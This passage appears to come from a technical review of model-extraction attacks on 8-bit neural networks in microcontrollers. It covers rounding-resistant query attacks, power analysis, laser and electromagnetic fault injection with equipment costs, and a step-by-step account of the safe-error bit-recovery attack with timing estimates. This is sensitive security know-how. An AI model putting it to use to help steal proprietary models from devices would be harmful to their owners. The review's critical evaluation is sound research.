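*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounded outputs as a defence against attacks that solve equations for a model's parameters. Rounding scores to two or three decimals weakened those attacks, but they still did far better than an attack that used only labels. NNoM's scores are about as coarse as two decimals, so the rounding on 8-bit devices seems unlikely to stop equation-solving attacks. The result may not extend to attacks on deep ReLU networks, because those depend on tiny differences, whereas the equations can use inputs that lie far apart.

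In the MIT student project *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against the 2020 attack, then designed a new attack to get around it. The new attack moves the input as far as it can without making a neuron switch, rather than as little as possible like the original, and counts how many rounding steps the output crosses. The table gives the number of successful runs.

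| Bits in the output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 of 9 | not reported |
| 32 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | not reported | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | not reported | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

At 8 bits their rounding step is 1/128, almost the same as in NNoM, and both attacks failed every time. In a second experiment, they rounded only the weights and kept the arithmetic and outputs in full precision. The original attack worked at 16 bits and failed at 8. A real 8-bit chip rounds the weights, activations and output together, so it should be harder to attack than either experiment suggests.

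The evidence is thin, though, because the networks in the last column had only 10 or 20 hidden neurons, and a run counted as successful if the copy's average error was below half the average output. Noman and colleagues also mention a preliminary success at 8 bits with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. This is odd because they describe the attack as more error-prone on deeper networks, and the experiment would have to be repeated before anyone could draw conclusions from it.

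*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) argues that limiting output precision does not generally prevent extraction, since hard-label attacks exist. This is correct for a server that rounds only its answer, but does not necessarily hold for an 8-bit chip. Precision also matters more in deeper networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction* warns that rounding errors accumulate during the attack, so larger networks may require more precise calculations.

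An 8-bit network does favour the adversary in one way, because each weight has only 256 possible values. An estimate of 125.3 is enough to conclude that the chip stores 125. The 2020 attack recovered its largest network to within about 2⁻²⁵, far more accurately than this requires. An attack designed for integer networks might exploit this, so it is too early to rule out exact extraction by query on such devices. But none of these experiments shows it working on a network that computes entirely in 8 bits.

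### Matching guessed weights to measured power

An adversary who can open the product can also measure the chip's power use, which depends slightly on the numbers the chip is handling. A common approximation is that power use rises with the number of ones in their binary form, called the *Hamming weight*. In *correlation power analysis*, the adversary sends known inputs, records the power used during a particular multiplication, and checks which candidate value for the network's weight best predicts the measurements.

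Suppose the unknown weight is 5. The table shows the product of each input with three candidate weights, and the number of ones in each product.

| Input | Weight 5 | Weight 7 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15: 4 ones | 21: 3 ones | 30: 4 ones |
| 5 | 25: 3 ones | 35: 3 ones | 50: 3 ones |
| 7 | 35: 3 ones | 49: 3 ones | 70: 3 ones |
| 13 | 65: 2 ones | 91: 5 ones | 130: 2 ones |

If the measured power falls steadily from the first row to the last, apart from a tie in the middle, the weight can't be 7. It could be 5 or 10, because doubling a number shifts its bits to the left without changing the number of ones. To tell 5 and 10 apart, the adversary can look at the next operation, when the chip adds the product to a running total. For an input of 3, the product is 15 or 30. If the running total is 9, adding 15 gives 24, which has two ones in binary, while adding 30 gives 39, which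 has four.

Real measurements are noisy, so the adversary repeats this with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Once they have every weight in the first layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs for the second layer. A mistake in one layer therefore affects the predictions for all later ones.

Quantization helps the adversary by reducing the number of candidates for each weight. An 8-bit weight has 256 candidates, while a 32-bit floating-point weight has more than four billion. Even if an optimized library multiplies two pairs of numbers in one instruction, the adversary has only 65,536 combinations of the two weights to test. This advantage follows from the arithmetic, but the main microcontroller experiments on weight recovery used floating-point networks and did not measure it.

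### What the microcontroller experiments recovered

Batina and colleagues estimated weights on an 8-bit AVR chip with a precision of up to 0.01. The chip was handling real numbers, so these estimates were approximate, but the same precision would be close to exact for a network quantized in steps of 1/128. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* targeted the Cortex-M7, a much faster processor, and refined each 32-bit weight in several rounds. It describes the extraction of a complete network as an open problem, and biases as the critical difficulty. This is plausible because a bias is not multiplied by a known input, which gives the adversary less variation to work with. Hector and colleagues' two networks have no biases, which would make them easier targets.

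Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) achieved the most precise result in *Guess My Weight*, recovering all 32 bits of a floating-point weight, 1.43, from a small network on a Cortex-M4. In an initial profiling phase, they recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights and learned how the power at five moments depends on the Hamming weight of the product.

To avoid testing billions of candidates, the attack searched in stages. It first tried 40,001 values between −2 and 2, using only the leading bits of the product. The six best candidates were 1.43, −1.43 and four values close to 1.43 divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16. This is the floating-point version of the confusion between 5 and 10. The attack then searched more finely around each of the six, and finally compared 22,550 exact values. It found the exact weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces from the target, and in every trial with 263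 or more.

Fillo and colleagues attacked only one of the network's 67 weights. It was the easiest one, because the chip uses it first and multiplies it by a number that the adversary chooses. They practised on the same physical board they later attacked, and the firmware raised a signal just before the network started. The chip also performed floating-point arithmetic in software, in many separate steps, several of which leaked. A doorbell with an 8-bit network would not signal when the network starts and would use shorter integer operations, so the figure of 171 traces is a poor guide to how many measurements an attack on it would take.

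Recovering a whole network is harder than recovering one weight. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulates the attack for an adversary who sees the Hamming weight without noise. Attacking the cipher AES took fewer than ten such traces. Producing a copy of an eight-layer CNN with about the original's accuracy took 5,000, and doing the same for VGG-11, an 11-layer network, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, 200,000 were not enough. Recovering exact weights is much harder and could take more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million.

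Qaiss and colleagues considered small graphics processors running networks with 16-bit floating-point numbers. They give two reasons for the difficulty, and only the second clearly applies to an 8-bit microcontroller. The first is that adding a small product to a large total in floating-point arithmetic may leave the total unchanged, so different weights produce identical results. Integer addition doesn't have this problem as long as the total fits in its register. The second is that values vary less in the deeper layers. ReLU makes this worse because it sets many activations to zero, and zero times any weight is zero. If an adversary sends random noise, some neurons in these layers may hardly ever respond. Qaiss and colleagues got more variation by sending the kind of data the network was made for.

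### Splitting the network with a side channel

Queries and passive measurements have complementary weaknesses. Queries reveal only the last layer's output, while a power or electromagnetic trace contains information from the middle of the network. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks via Side-Channel Attacks*. They used measurements to split the network into linear parts, then calculated each part's weights with methods from the query attacks. The only network outputs the adversary needs are hard labels, and no separate device is needed to practise on.

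They tested this on networks running on a microcontroller, including an MLP with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened MobileNetV1. MobileNet contains layer types that the earlier hard-label attacks could not handle, and Huckelberry and colleagues' person detector belongs to the same family. The copies' fidelity was 93.2% for the MLP and 88.4% for the MobileNet. Adversarial examples made on the copies fooled the original networks in 95.8% and 96.7% of cases, respectively.

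This attack is the closest in this section to an attack on a real product, because the victims are large, ran on a microcontroller and returned only labels. Its fidelity is higher than the 82 to 84% that Huckelberry and colleagues' better copies reached by training on labels, although the victims differ. Its fidelity is still well below 100%, so the copies were not functionally equivalent to the originals.

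The attack by Coqueret and colleagues, for which they list a 64-bit data type, also depends on high numerical precision. In that format, the MLP's weights would take up 13.6 MB, many times the flash memory of the boards described earlier, so a manufacturer would have good reason to quantize them. The side channel would still work on the quantized network, but calculating the weights relies on small differences that 8-bit rounding removes.

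## Which faults can be produced, and with what equipment

An adversary can measure side channels while the chip runs normally, or disturb the chip and learn from its errors. Hector and colleagues extract weights the second way, but their method needs an error that depends on the stored bit, and most faults that researchers have injected into neural networks do not.

### Which faults depend on the stored bit

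A *bit flip* inverts a bit whatever its value. A *bit-set* fault can only turn a 0 into a 1, and a *bit-reset* fault can only turn a 1 into a 0. A fault can also make the processor skip an instruction, leaving the data intact.

In *Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) measured the bit-set faults caused by firing a laser at a microcontroller while it loaded a weight of 32. They moved the laser from one bit to the next. The last column of the table shows what bit flips would have done.

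| Value of the targeted bit | Stored bit | Weight after the bit-set (measured) | Weight after a bit flip (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 0 | −96 | −96 |
| 64 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 1 | 0 | 33 | 33 |

The bit-set left the weight at 32 only where the stored bit was already 1, so someone who can tell whether the weight changed can tell what the bit was. The safe-error attack relies on this. Bit-resets would work equally well, with 0 and 1 exchanged. A bit flip changes the weight in every row, so the mere fact of a change reveals nothing. (*SNIFF* does extract weights with flips, but it calculates them from the size of the change in the scores.)

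A skipped instruction is even less informative. If the processor skips the load of a weight, it uses the value already in the register. If that value is the previous weight, an unchanged output suggests at most that the two weights are equal.

### Voltage, clock, electromagnetic pulse and laser

A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the chip's power supply, and a clock glitch disturbs the signal that sets the processor's pace. Both affect the whole chip. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil affects the region beneath the coil, and a laser can affect single bits. *DeepLaser* (2018) attributes the choice among these methods mostly to the adversary's budget and expertise.

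The prices below are the ones given earlier from *Automotive Hardware Attacks* and from Plin's attack on the RP2350A4.

| Method | Reach | Preparation | Main skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Whole chip | Access to the supply line, perhaps changes to the circuit board | Finding the right moment and strength | From tens of dollars |
| Clock glitch | Whole chip | Control of the clock signal | Finding the right moment | Low |
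| Electromagnetic pulse | A region of the chip | None, since the pulse passes through the package | Also finding a sensitive spot | From a few hundred dollars |
| Laser | Down to one bit | Removing part of the package to expose the silicon | Also opening the chip without breaking it, and locating the bits | About $250,000 for Plin's setup |

Some microcontrollers generate their clock internally, so an adversary has no external clock signal to disturb. For the other methods, the particular product matters less than the precision the adversary wants. Hector and colleagues, for example, class electromagnetic injection as moderate to high in cost, while *The Weight of a Bit* describes its own electromagnetic equipment as low-cost. The experiments in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) needed a very precise probe, because the pulses had the intended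 effect only in an area of 0.2 by 0.1 mm, or 1/800 of the 4 by 4 mm chip.

Rowhammer, the method behind *DeepSteal*, would be cheaper than any of these because it needs no equipment, but it relies on a weakness of DRAM. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks and needs constant refreshing, and rapid access to one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. Flash holds its charge behind an insulating layer for years without refreshing, so reading one row repeatedly doesn't have this effect. Rowhammer also requires the adversary to run a program on the victim's machine. A doorbell normally runs only the manufacturer's firmware, and an adversary who could add code to it could probably just read the weights.

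### Why a laser turns a 0 into a 1

A flash cell is a transistor that stores charge on an isolated floating gate. In most designs, a charged cell represents 0 and lets little current through, while an uncharged cell represents 1 and lets more through. To read a bit, the chip compares the cell's current with a fixed reference. Laser light creates an extra current in the silicon, which adds to the cell's own.

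Suppose the reference current is 10 units, a cell storing 0 draws 4, and a cell storing 1 draws 16. A laser that adds 8 units raises these to 12 and 24, both above the reference, so the chip reads both cells as 1. The fault works in only one direction because extra current can never push a 1 below the reference. If a manufacturer used the opposite convention, with the higher current representing 0, the laser would cause bit-resets instead.

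*Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (Colombier, Menu et al., 2018) shows that a laser can change single bits of a program's instructions as a 32-bit microcontroller reads them from flash. The error occurs only in the copy that the processor fetches. The stored value does not change, so the next read is correct and the adversary can repeat the experiment.

Hector and colleagues credit this work and a related study with two results that their own attack depends on: the experimenters could choose which of the 32 bits that the chip reads together to set, and setting it succeeded 100% of the time. That rate is for laser shots at the right place and moment, and doesn't account for the effort of finding either. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* confirms single-bit faults in both code and data, on memories from two manufacturers, even with a laser spot far wider than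 a memory cell.

A wide laser spot can hit a single bit because of how the memory is laid out. In the chip that Dumont and colleagues used, bits at the same position in each 32-bit word lie in the same strip of the flash. Moving the laser across the strips changed which bit it set, but moving it along a strip did not. An attacker therefore selects the bit by positioning the laser and the word, which holds four 8-bit weights, by timing the shot.

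### Faults in running networks

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, used these faults on a complete network in a Cortex-M3. The network sorted irises into three species and had 40 weights in its hidden layer. They aimed the laser at one strip and fired each time the chip loaded a weight. At the most harmful position, changing only five bits cut accuracy from 96% to 30%, about what random guessing would give. Four weights share a word, so the laser could reach ten of the 40 weights at a time. Five of those ten did not change, presumably because the targeted bit was already 1.

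One laser spot reaches only a quarter of the weights per run, which Dumont and colleagues consider a limitation. This does limit an adversary who wants to sabotage the network, but one who wants to extract weights tests one bit at a time anyway and needs precision and repeatability more than coverage. Both were very good. The faults appeared at the same positions each time, even with different weights in the memory.

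Gaine and colleagues attacked the program instead of the weights. They used electromagnetic pulses and, in one experiment, a laser to disturb a Cortex-M4 running an 8-bit clothing classifier with 70,914 parameters. If the processor skips the instruction at the end of the loop over the first layer's filters, it exits the loop without computing the remaining filters. Exiting after the first of the 32 filters reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, while exiting about halfway through barely affected it. The measurements agreed closely with simulations, except that some pulses failed and others crashed the board. The experiments are good evidence that skipping a single instruction can ruin a prediction, but the attack does not reveal any bits of the weights.

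*The Weight of a Bit*, from February 2026, compares how electromagnetic pulses affect networks with weights in four number formats. After a single injection, networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy. Networks with integer weights lost less, and an 8-bit version of VGG-11 still classified about 70% of pictures correctly. One wrong bit in the exponent of a floating-point number can change its size enormously. In the 2022 experiments by Dumont and colleagues, a fault that set one bit to 1 changed a floating-point weight from 2 to 512. In an 8-bit integer weight, one wrong bit can change the value by at most 128 steps.

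This robustness mostly hinders extraction, because a fault that barely disturbs the network may not change its rounded scores. The experiment doesn't measure that effect, though. Its networks are also far too large for the microcontrollers described earlier, and the pulses hit a memory chip that held the weights, not the flash inside a microcontroller.

In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a fault does to individual instructions. They used a Cortex-M4 and the same software libraries as Hector and colleagues. In one test, the processor was loading a pixel with the value 73 into a register that still held the previous pixel, 54. After an electromagnetic pulse, the register held 0. A skipped load would have left 54, so the pulse had corrupted the value. If an adversary could zero a weight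 in this way, an unchanged output would show only that the weight was already zero or didn't matter for that input.

The next table shows how often they produced the change they wanted.

| Part of the program | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input picture (digits) | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer (digits) | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer (digits) | 17.8% | 100% |
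| Second convolutional layer (CIFAR-10) | 5.8% | 100% |
| One multiplication instruction (digits) | 13.0% | not reported |

Hommes and colleagues found the cheapest method almost perfectly reliable in three of the four rows where they tried it, though the two methods can't be compared directly because they ran on different boards at different speeds. However, the researchers searched for a change that recurred, such as a particular byte becoming 127, rather than choosing one in advance, and then built a network with a hidden reaction to that value. This attack requires modifying the network before it is sold, and somebody who can do that already has the model and has no reason to extract it.

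They can also try again until the fault works, which took a median of six attempts in the last row. Unreliable faults are a bigger problem for the safe-error attack. If an electromagnetic pulse could set a chosen bit but succeeded only 13% of the time, an unchanged output could mean either that the bit was already 1 or that the pulse had failed. The adversary would have to see no change in 34 pulses before the chance that all of them had failed dropped below 1%, whereas one shot from Colombier and colleagues' laser would be enough.

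Faults produced with cheaper equipment can support another kind of extraction. Hommes and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by Mun and others that used electromagnetic pulses against the output layer of a network on an 8-bit chip to recover weights and biases. The experiment covered only that layer.

### How practical the equipment is

In *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, Breier and Hou (2022) review the common fault injection techniques. They consider the attacks practical in many scenarios, especially where the adversary has physical access, since the injection devices often cost less than $1,000.

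That is convincing for voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses. It doesn't show that such equipment is enough for weight extraction, because none of the microcontroller experiments above set a chosen bit to 1 with a device in that price range. Hommes and colleagues are more doubtful about lasers, arguing that the need to open the chip and use specialized laboratory instruments limits laser attacks in the real world.

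The improvised laser rig in the RP2350 contest weakens the objection that laser faults require specialized equipment, and single-bit faults don't seem to need a very small laser spot. A demonstration is still needed to show that such a rig can set chosen bits in flash tens of thousands of times without missing. Opening the chip is routine in a security laboratory, but each failed attempt may destroy the target device, such as a doorbell.

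### What a clone device cannot supply

The adversary can find the right position for the laser without touching the victim's device. They write known values to the flash of a clone device, fire the laser and read the values back, which shows where each bit lies. *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole flash of a Cortex-M3 microcontroller in a similar way, down to the order of the bits. The map should hold for other chips of the same type.

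However, when each weight is loaded depends on the victim's program. Every experiment above that timed a fault in a running Cortex-M network had help from the target with the timing.

| Experiment | Fault | What told the equipment when to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Dumont and colleagues (2023) | Bit-set in a weight, by laser | A signal that they wrote into the code just before the weight load |
| Gaine and colleagues | Skipped instruction, by pulse or laser | A signal from the target |
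| Hommes and colleagues | Changed byte, by pulse or voltage glitch | A signal from the target at the start of the operation |
| Hector and colleagues' laser trial | Bit-set in a weight | A signal that marked the weight load |

A doorbell's firmware gives no such signal. Hommes and colleagues, like Hector and colleagues, propose using a side channel instead, but their experiments rely on the signal.

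Part of the timing is easy to work out, because an adversary who has taken the camera's place knows exactly when each picture ends and can count from there. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injations* (2021) describes a similar setup in which the attackers' own circuit board sent commands to a protected memory chip and generated the timing signals. In a plain fully connected layer, the program repeats the same few instructions for every weight, so it should load the weights at regular intervals. An adversary who also knows the architecture and the software library could measure those intervals by running a network of the same shape on the clone device.

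Timing the fault to hit a chosen weight is harder. Different compiler settings would shift the timing, and so would an interrupt from the doorbell's radio. An error of one step would set a bit in the wrong word, and the adversary could not tell from the output that the result belonged to another weight. Most of the demonstrations also ran at low speed. Dumont and colleagues ran their chip at 8 MHz, where one clock cycle lasts 125 nanoseconds. On the fastest chip in the first section, which runs at 480 MHz, a cycle lasts about two nanoseconds. Gaine and colleagues halved their chip's speed for the laser and still found it so hard to hit a particular filter that they tested only the first one.

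Hector and colleagues' simulations change a weight for the entire run, but a laser changes only one read of it. This difference matters in convolutional layers. The first layer of their CNN uses each weight at 1,024 positions in the picture, and unless the library keeps the weight in a register, the processor fetches it repeatedly. The adversary would then need a correctly timed shot for every fetch to get the simulated effect. The MLP uses each weight only once per picture, so one shot is enough.

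Grandamme and colleagues avoided the need for timing by firing the laser at a chip with its power off. The light heats the flash cells until some of their charge escapes, which permanently changes a stored 0 to a 1. The team used such faults to recover an encryption key from an STM32F1 microcontroller. No sensor on the chip can detect the attack, because the sensors are off too.

It suits neural networks much less well. Each series of laser shots took about 17 minutes, so testing the sign bits of all 89,440 weights in the CNN one by one would take 2.8 years. Each 0 that the adversary found would also permanently become a 1, so the network would deteriorate during the attack. Finally, the adversary has to know where in the flash the weights are. Grandamme and colleagues assume that the adversary already has the firmware, which contains the very weights the attack is meant to recover.

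## From faults to weight bits: the safe-error attack

A laser can briefly set a chosen weight bit to 1, but the adversary sees only the network's scores and can't directly observe whether the weight changed. In 2023, Hector and colleagues showed how to infer the bits from those scores with the *safe-error attack*, which Yen and Joye had described for secret keys in 2000.

### What a single fault reveals

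The adversary sends an input and records the scores. They then send it again, using the laser to set one bit of one weight to 1 as the chip reads it. If any score differs, the weight changed, so the bit was 0. If all the scores are the same, the bit may already have been 1, or it may have been 0 and the change was too small to affect the scores.

This doubt does not arise with an encryption key, because changing one of its bits normally changes the ciphertext. In a neural network, many small changes to the weights leave the output the same. In the NNoM code that Dumont and colleagues print, a neuron adds up its products, shifts the sum to the right and clips the result to 8 bits. Suppose the sum is 1,000 and the shift is seven places, which divides by 128 and rounds down, so the neuron outputs 7. If a fault raises one weight by 2 and that weight's input is 10, the sum becomes 1,020 and the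 output is still 7. If a fault instead lowers the same weight by 128, the sum falls to −280 and ReLU sets the output to 0.

A change that survives this step can still disappear in a later layer or when the chip rounds the scores. Hector and colleagues say their attack easily extracts most of the bits when only the stored weights are quantized, so the difficulty comes from the 8-bit activations and scores.

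### The bits of the weight 125

Hector and colleagues illustrate the attack with the weight of 125 from the first section.

| Value of the bit | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight after a bit-set | −3 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 127 | 125 |
| Proved by changed scores | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
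| After filling in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |

If the changes to the first and seventh bits both reach the scores, the adversary knows that these two bits are 0.

The last row applies a rule that Hector and colleagues call the Least Significant Bit Leakage principle. Changing the seventh bit moves the weight by only 2, and the scores changed. If any of the second to sixth bits were 0, the fault would have moved the weight by between 4 and 64, which should have changed the scores too. The scores didn't change for those five bits, so the adversary assumes that they are all 1. Hector and colleagues write that the rule increases the number of known bits from two to six, but two proved bits and five assumed ones make seven. Only the last bit is unknown, so the weight is 124 or 125.

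The rule is a guess, and it seems most likely to fail on the sign bit. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs are zero or positive because they have passed through ReLU. Setting the sign bit lowers the weight by 128, which can only lower the neuron's sum. If the neuron was already off, it stays off and the scores don't change. Setting the seventh bit raises the weight by 2, which may be enough to switch the neuron on. The adversary would then see a change for the seventh bit but none for the sign bit, fill in the sign bit as 1, and conclude that the weight is −3 or −4 when it is actually 125.

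Such errors become rare once the adversary has tried enough inputs, because some of those inputs activate the neuron. In Hector and colleagues' simulations, fewer than 1% of the filled-in bits were wrong after 150 inputs for the CNN and 300 for the MLP.

### Negative weights

The attack relies on this rule more than the example suggests. A negative weight has a sign bit of 1, and a bit-set never changes a 1, so the attack can never prove that a weight is negative. It can only infer the sign after finding a 0 further to the right.

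How easily the attack finds a 0 bit depends on the weight, and small negative weights are the hardest to recover. In −40 (11011000), the first 0 has a value of 32, so setting it to 1 changes the weight considerably. In −3 (11111101), the only 0 has a value of 2, so setting it changes the weight much less. The weight −1 (11111111) has no 0, so the attack recovers nothing.

Hector and colleagues used 5,000 inputs on the CNN to measure how much the rule adds. Changed scores alone revealed 47.05% of all the bits, and applying the rule raised this to 80.1%. If about half of the stored bits are 0, the faults revealed nearly all the zeros, and the rule filled in most of the ones. The rule cannot fill in ones to the right of the last 0, such as the last bit of 125. In random 8-bit patterns, such ones make up about one bit in eight, so 80.1% may not be far below the maximum.

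### Why uncertain predictions leak more

The choice of input greatly affects how many faults become visible. Hector and colleagues sorted test pictures by the scores they produced. A "Certain" picture produces the maximum score of 127 for one class and 0 for every other class, while an "Uncertain" one produces a nonzero score for at least two classes. The first row of the table follows from the networks' accuracies on the two groups.

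| | MLP, Certain | MLP, Uncertain | CNN, Certain | CNN, Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test pictures (calculated) | 89% | 11% | 64% | 36% |
| Victim's accuracy | 98.2% | 68.07% | 92.23% | 57.07% |
| Pictures that reveal no bit | 47.65% | 0% | 14.23% | 0% |
| Average number of bits revealed | 131 | 8,438 | 1,656 | 55,388 |

An Uncertain picture reveals 64 times as many bits as a Certain one for the MLP and 33 times as many for the CNN, because of the softmax function and the rounding that follows it. In a network with two classes, if the first class leads by 10 before softmax, its score is 126.99, which rounds to 127. If a fault reduces the lead to 8, the score is 126.96 and still rounds to 127. If the lead is only 0.5, the score is 79, and a fault that reduces the lead to 0.4 lowers the score to 76. This second fault is visible and the first is not, even though the second changes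 the lead by only a twentieth as much.

Hector and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how strongly each network's error responds to small changes in its weights. The response was much larger for Uncertain pictures in both networks.

Leakage also varies between the CNN's layers. For each layer, the next table shows the share of bits that an average Uncertain picture reveals and the number of times the network uses each weight. Both columns are calculated from their figures.

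| CNN layer | Uses of each weight per picture | Bits revealed by one Uncertain picture |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,024 | 37% |
| Second convolution | 256 | 16% |
| Third convolution | 64 | 3.7% |
| Final layer | 1 | 1.0% |

A wrong weight in the CNN's first layer affects the whole picture, so it is much more likely to change the prediction. In the MLP, which uses every weight once, the first layer leaked the least, at 0.7% of its bits per Uncertain picture. Since a real laser shot may change only one of the 1,024 reads of a weight in the CNN's first layer, that layer may leak far less than 37% in practice.

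### Random inputs and the genetic search

Uncertain test pictures are of limited use to an adversary who has little data. With the MLP, random noise can replace them, since 90.18% of 5,000 random inputs gave Uncertain predictions. Almost none did with the CNN, which assigned nearly all the noise to the same class with full confidence. Hector and colleagues saw the same behaviour in another CNN, VGG-8, with and without biases.

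They call this surprising but don't explain it. One possible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and then averages neighbouring results. Noise pictures have similar average textures, so the later layers may receive nearly the same numbers each time. An MLP has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can respond differently to each picture.

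For the CNN, they therefore craft inputs with a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates by selection and random change:

1. Create 150 noise pictures. Restricting the pixels to a narrower range than −127 to 127 helps the search, and starting several groups with different ranges gives more varied results.
2. Choose a target, which is a random set of scores with at least two nonzero classes and a total of 127.
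3. Send the pictures to the device and rank them by how close their scores are to the target.
4. Build the next group. For the CNN, they typically keep the best 60% and a random 20% of the rest, and make new pictures by adding noise to weaker ones or by swapping halves between two pictures.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until a picture matches the target, then start again with a new target.

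The search needs the device's scores but no faults, training data or knowledge of the weights. It is much easier than generating realistic pictures because the results don't have to look like cats or trucks.

Hector and colleagues don't report how many rounds a picture takes, so we don't know how long this stage takes. At 36,000 queries an hour, the rate given earlier for a Cortex-M7, one round of 150 pictures takes 15 seconds. They say the method has too many settings to choose, and suggest other ways to find Uncertain inputs.

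### Recovery in simulation

The simulated attack on the CNN recovered 80% of the most significant bits with 150 crafted inputs and 90% with 1,500. In the best case, it recovered over 80% of the bits in each of the six leading positions. About 250 inputs yielded 80% of all the bits the attack ever recovered from the CNN, and inputs after the first 1,500 added very few.

For the MLP, random inputs produced similar results. Dumont and colleagues had already simulated a simpler version of the attack on an MLP of the same size. They tested only the sign bits, with 500 random inputs, and assumed that every sign bit without a visible effect was 1. This recovered 91.9% of the sign bits.

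The simulations are good evidence about the arithmetic, because Hector and colleagues built software that gives the same outputs, layer by layer, as NNoM on a Cortex-M chip. But every simulated fault hits the right bit at the right time, so the simulations don't test the physical attack.

Recovering 90% of the sign bits is also not enough to copy the CNN accurately. The signs of about 8,900 weights remain unknown, as do many lower bits. When Hector and colleagues set the recovered bits and filled in the rest at random, the CNN copy reached 26.02% accuracy, compared with the victim's 79.4%. The MLP copy reached 75.78% in the same test. The adversary therefore uses the recovered bits to guide the training of a substitute.

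### The test with a real laser

Hector and colleagues also tried the attack on a chip, using the same 8 MHz Cortex-M3 and laser setup as Dumont and colleagues. They attacked a much smaller network, an MLP for handwritten digits. To fit it on the chip, they first compressed each picture from 784 pixels to 50 numbers. The attack recovered 90% of the most significant bits in three hours with only 15 crafted inputs. The laser hit the chosen bits precisely and with perfect repeatability.

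This confirms that the safe-error attack can work on real hardware, which the simulations could not show. But besides knowing the weights and having a trigger signal, the researchers compiled the program without optimization, which spreads out the moments when the chip reads a weight. In the machine code that Dumont and colleagues print, the chip executes five instructions to fetch one weight. One reads the weight from flash, and the other four handle addresses and copy the result to SRAM.

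The slow clock also helped the attack. Each laser pulse lasted 200 nanoseconds, or 1.6 clock cycles at 8 MHz. On a Cortex-M7 at 216 MHz, the same pulse would last 43 cycles, during which optimized code could read several weights. An attack on a faster chip would need shorter pulses and better timing.

*Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools*, a summary from CEA-Leti, the French research institute behind this work, describes the result as extracting confidential information "from a protected black-box model". This description fits the adversary in the simulations better than the conditions of the laser test.

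### How long the attack takes

Hector and colleagues give a formula for the total time:

$$T=N_{inputs}\times N_{bits}\times \delta_{inf}$$

The adversary needs one run for every combination of input and bit. Each run takes a time *δ_inf*, which was 150 milliseconds in the laser test.

The formula seems at first to contradict the reported three hours. The paper describes the network as having "two linear layers (50 - 10 neurons)". With 50 inputs, 50 neurons in the first layer and 10 in the second, the network would have 3,000 weights, or 24,000 bits. Testing each bit with 15 inputs would take 15 hours.

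The 50 in the description must be the number of inputs. Dumont and colleagues used the same network and describe it as having 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and 620 parameters in total. (The output layer has another 10 neurons, and 20 of the parameters are biases.) The parameters take up 4,960 bits, and 4,960 × 15 × 0.15 seconds is 3.1 hours.

The network in the laser test was therefore 144 times smaller than the CNN, and the attack on it used a hundredth as many inputs. The next table applies the formula to both networks. The 99.1 milliseconds is the time Lai and colleagues measured for nearly the same CNN on a Cortex-M7.

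| Network | Bits tested | Inputs | Time per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | All | 15 | 150 ms | 3.1 hours |
| Small MLP | Sign bits | 15 | 150 ms | 23 minutes |
| CNN | All | 1,500 | 150 ms | 5.1 years |
| CNN | Sign bits | 1,500 | 150 ms | 233 days |
| CNN | Sign bits | 1,500 | 99.1 ms | 154 days |
| CNN | Sign bits | 150 | 99.1 ms | 15 days |

Five years of continuous laser shots is impractical for most adversaries and might destroy the chip. The CNN would take far longer than 150 milliseconds per run on the 8 MHz chip from the laser test, because it needs 12.3 million multiplications, compared with 600 for the small MLP.

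The adversary can stop testing a bit as soon as the scores change, because that settles its value. This saves time only for bits that are 0, since a bit that is 1 never changes the scores and the adversary has to try every input. If half the bits are 1, early stopping saves at most half the time, reducing 5.1 years to about 2.6 and 233 days to about 116.

Faster code would help the small network most. At 8 MHz, 150 milliseconds is 1.2 million clock cycles, or 2,000 per multiplication. Unoptimized code alone can hardly explain that, so much of the time probably goes to communication with the computer that controls the experiment. The CNN's time of 99.1 milliseconds is already based on optimized code.

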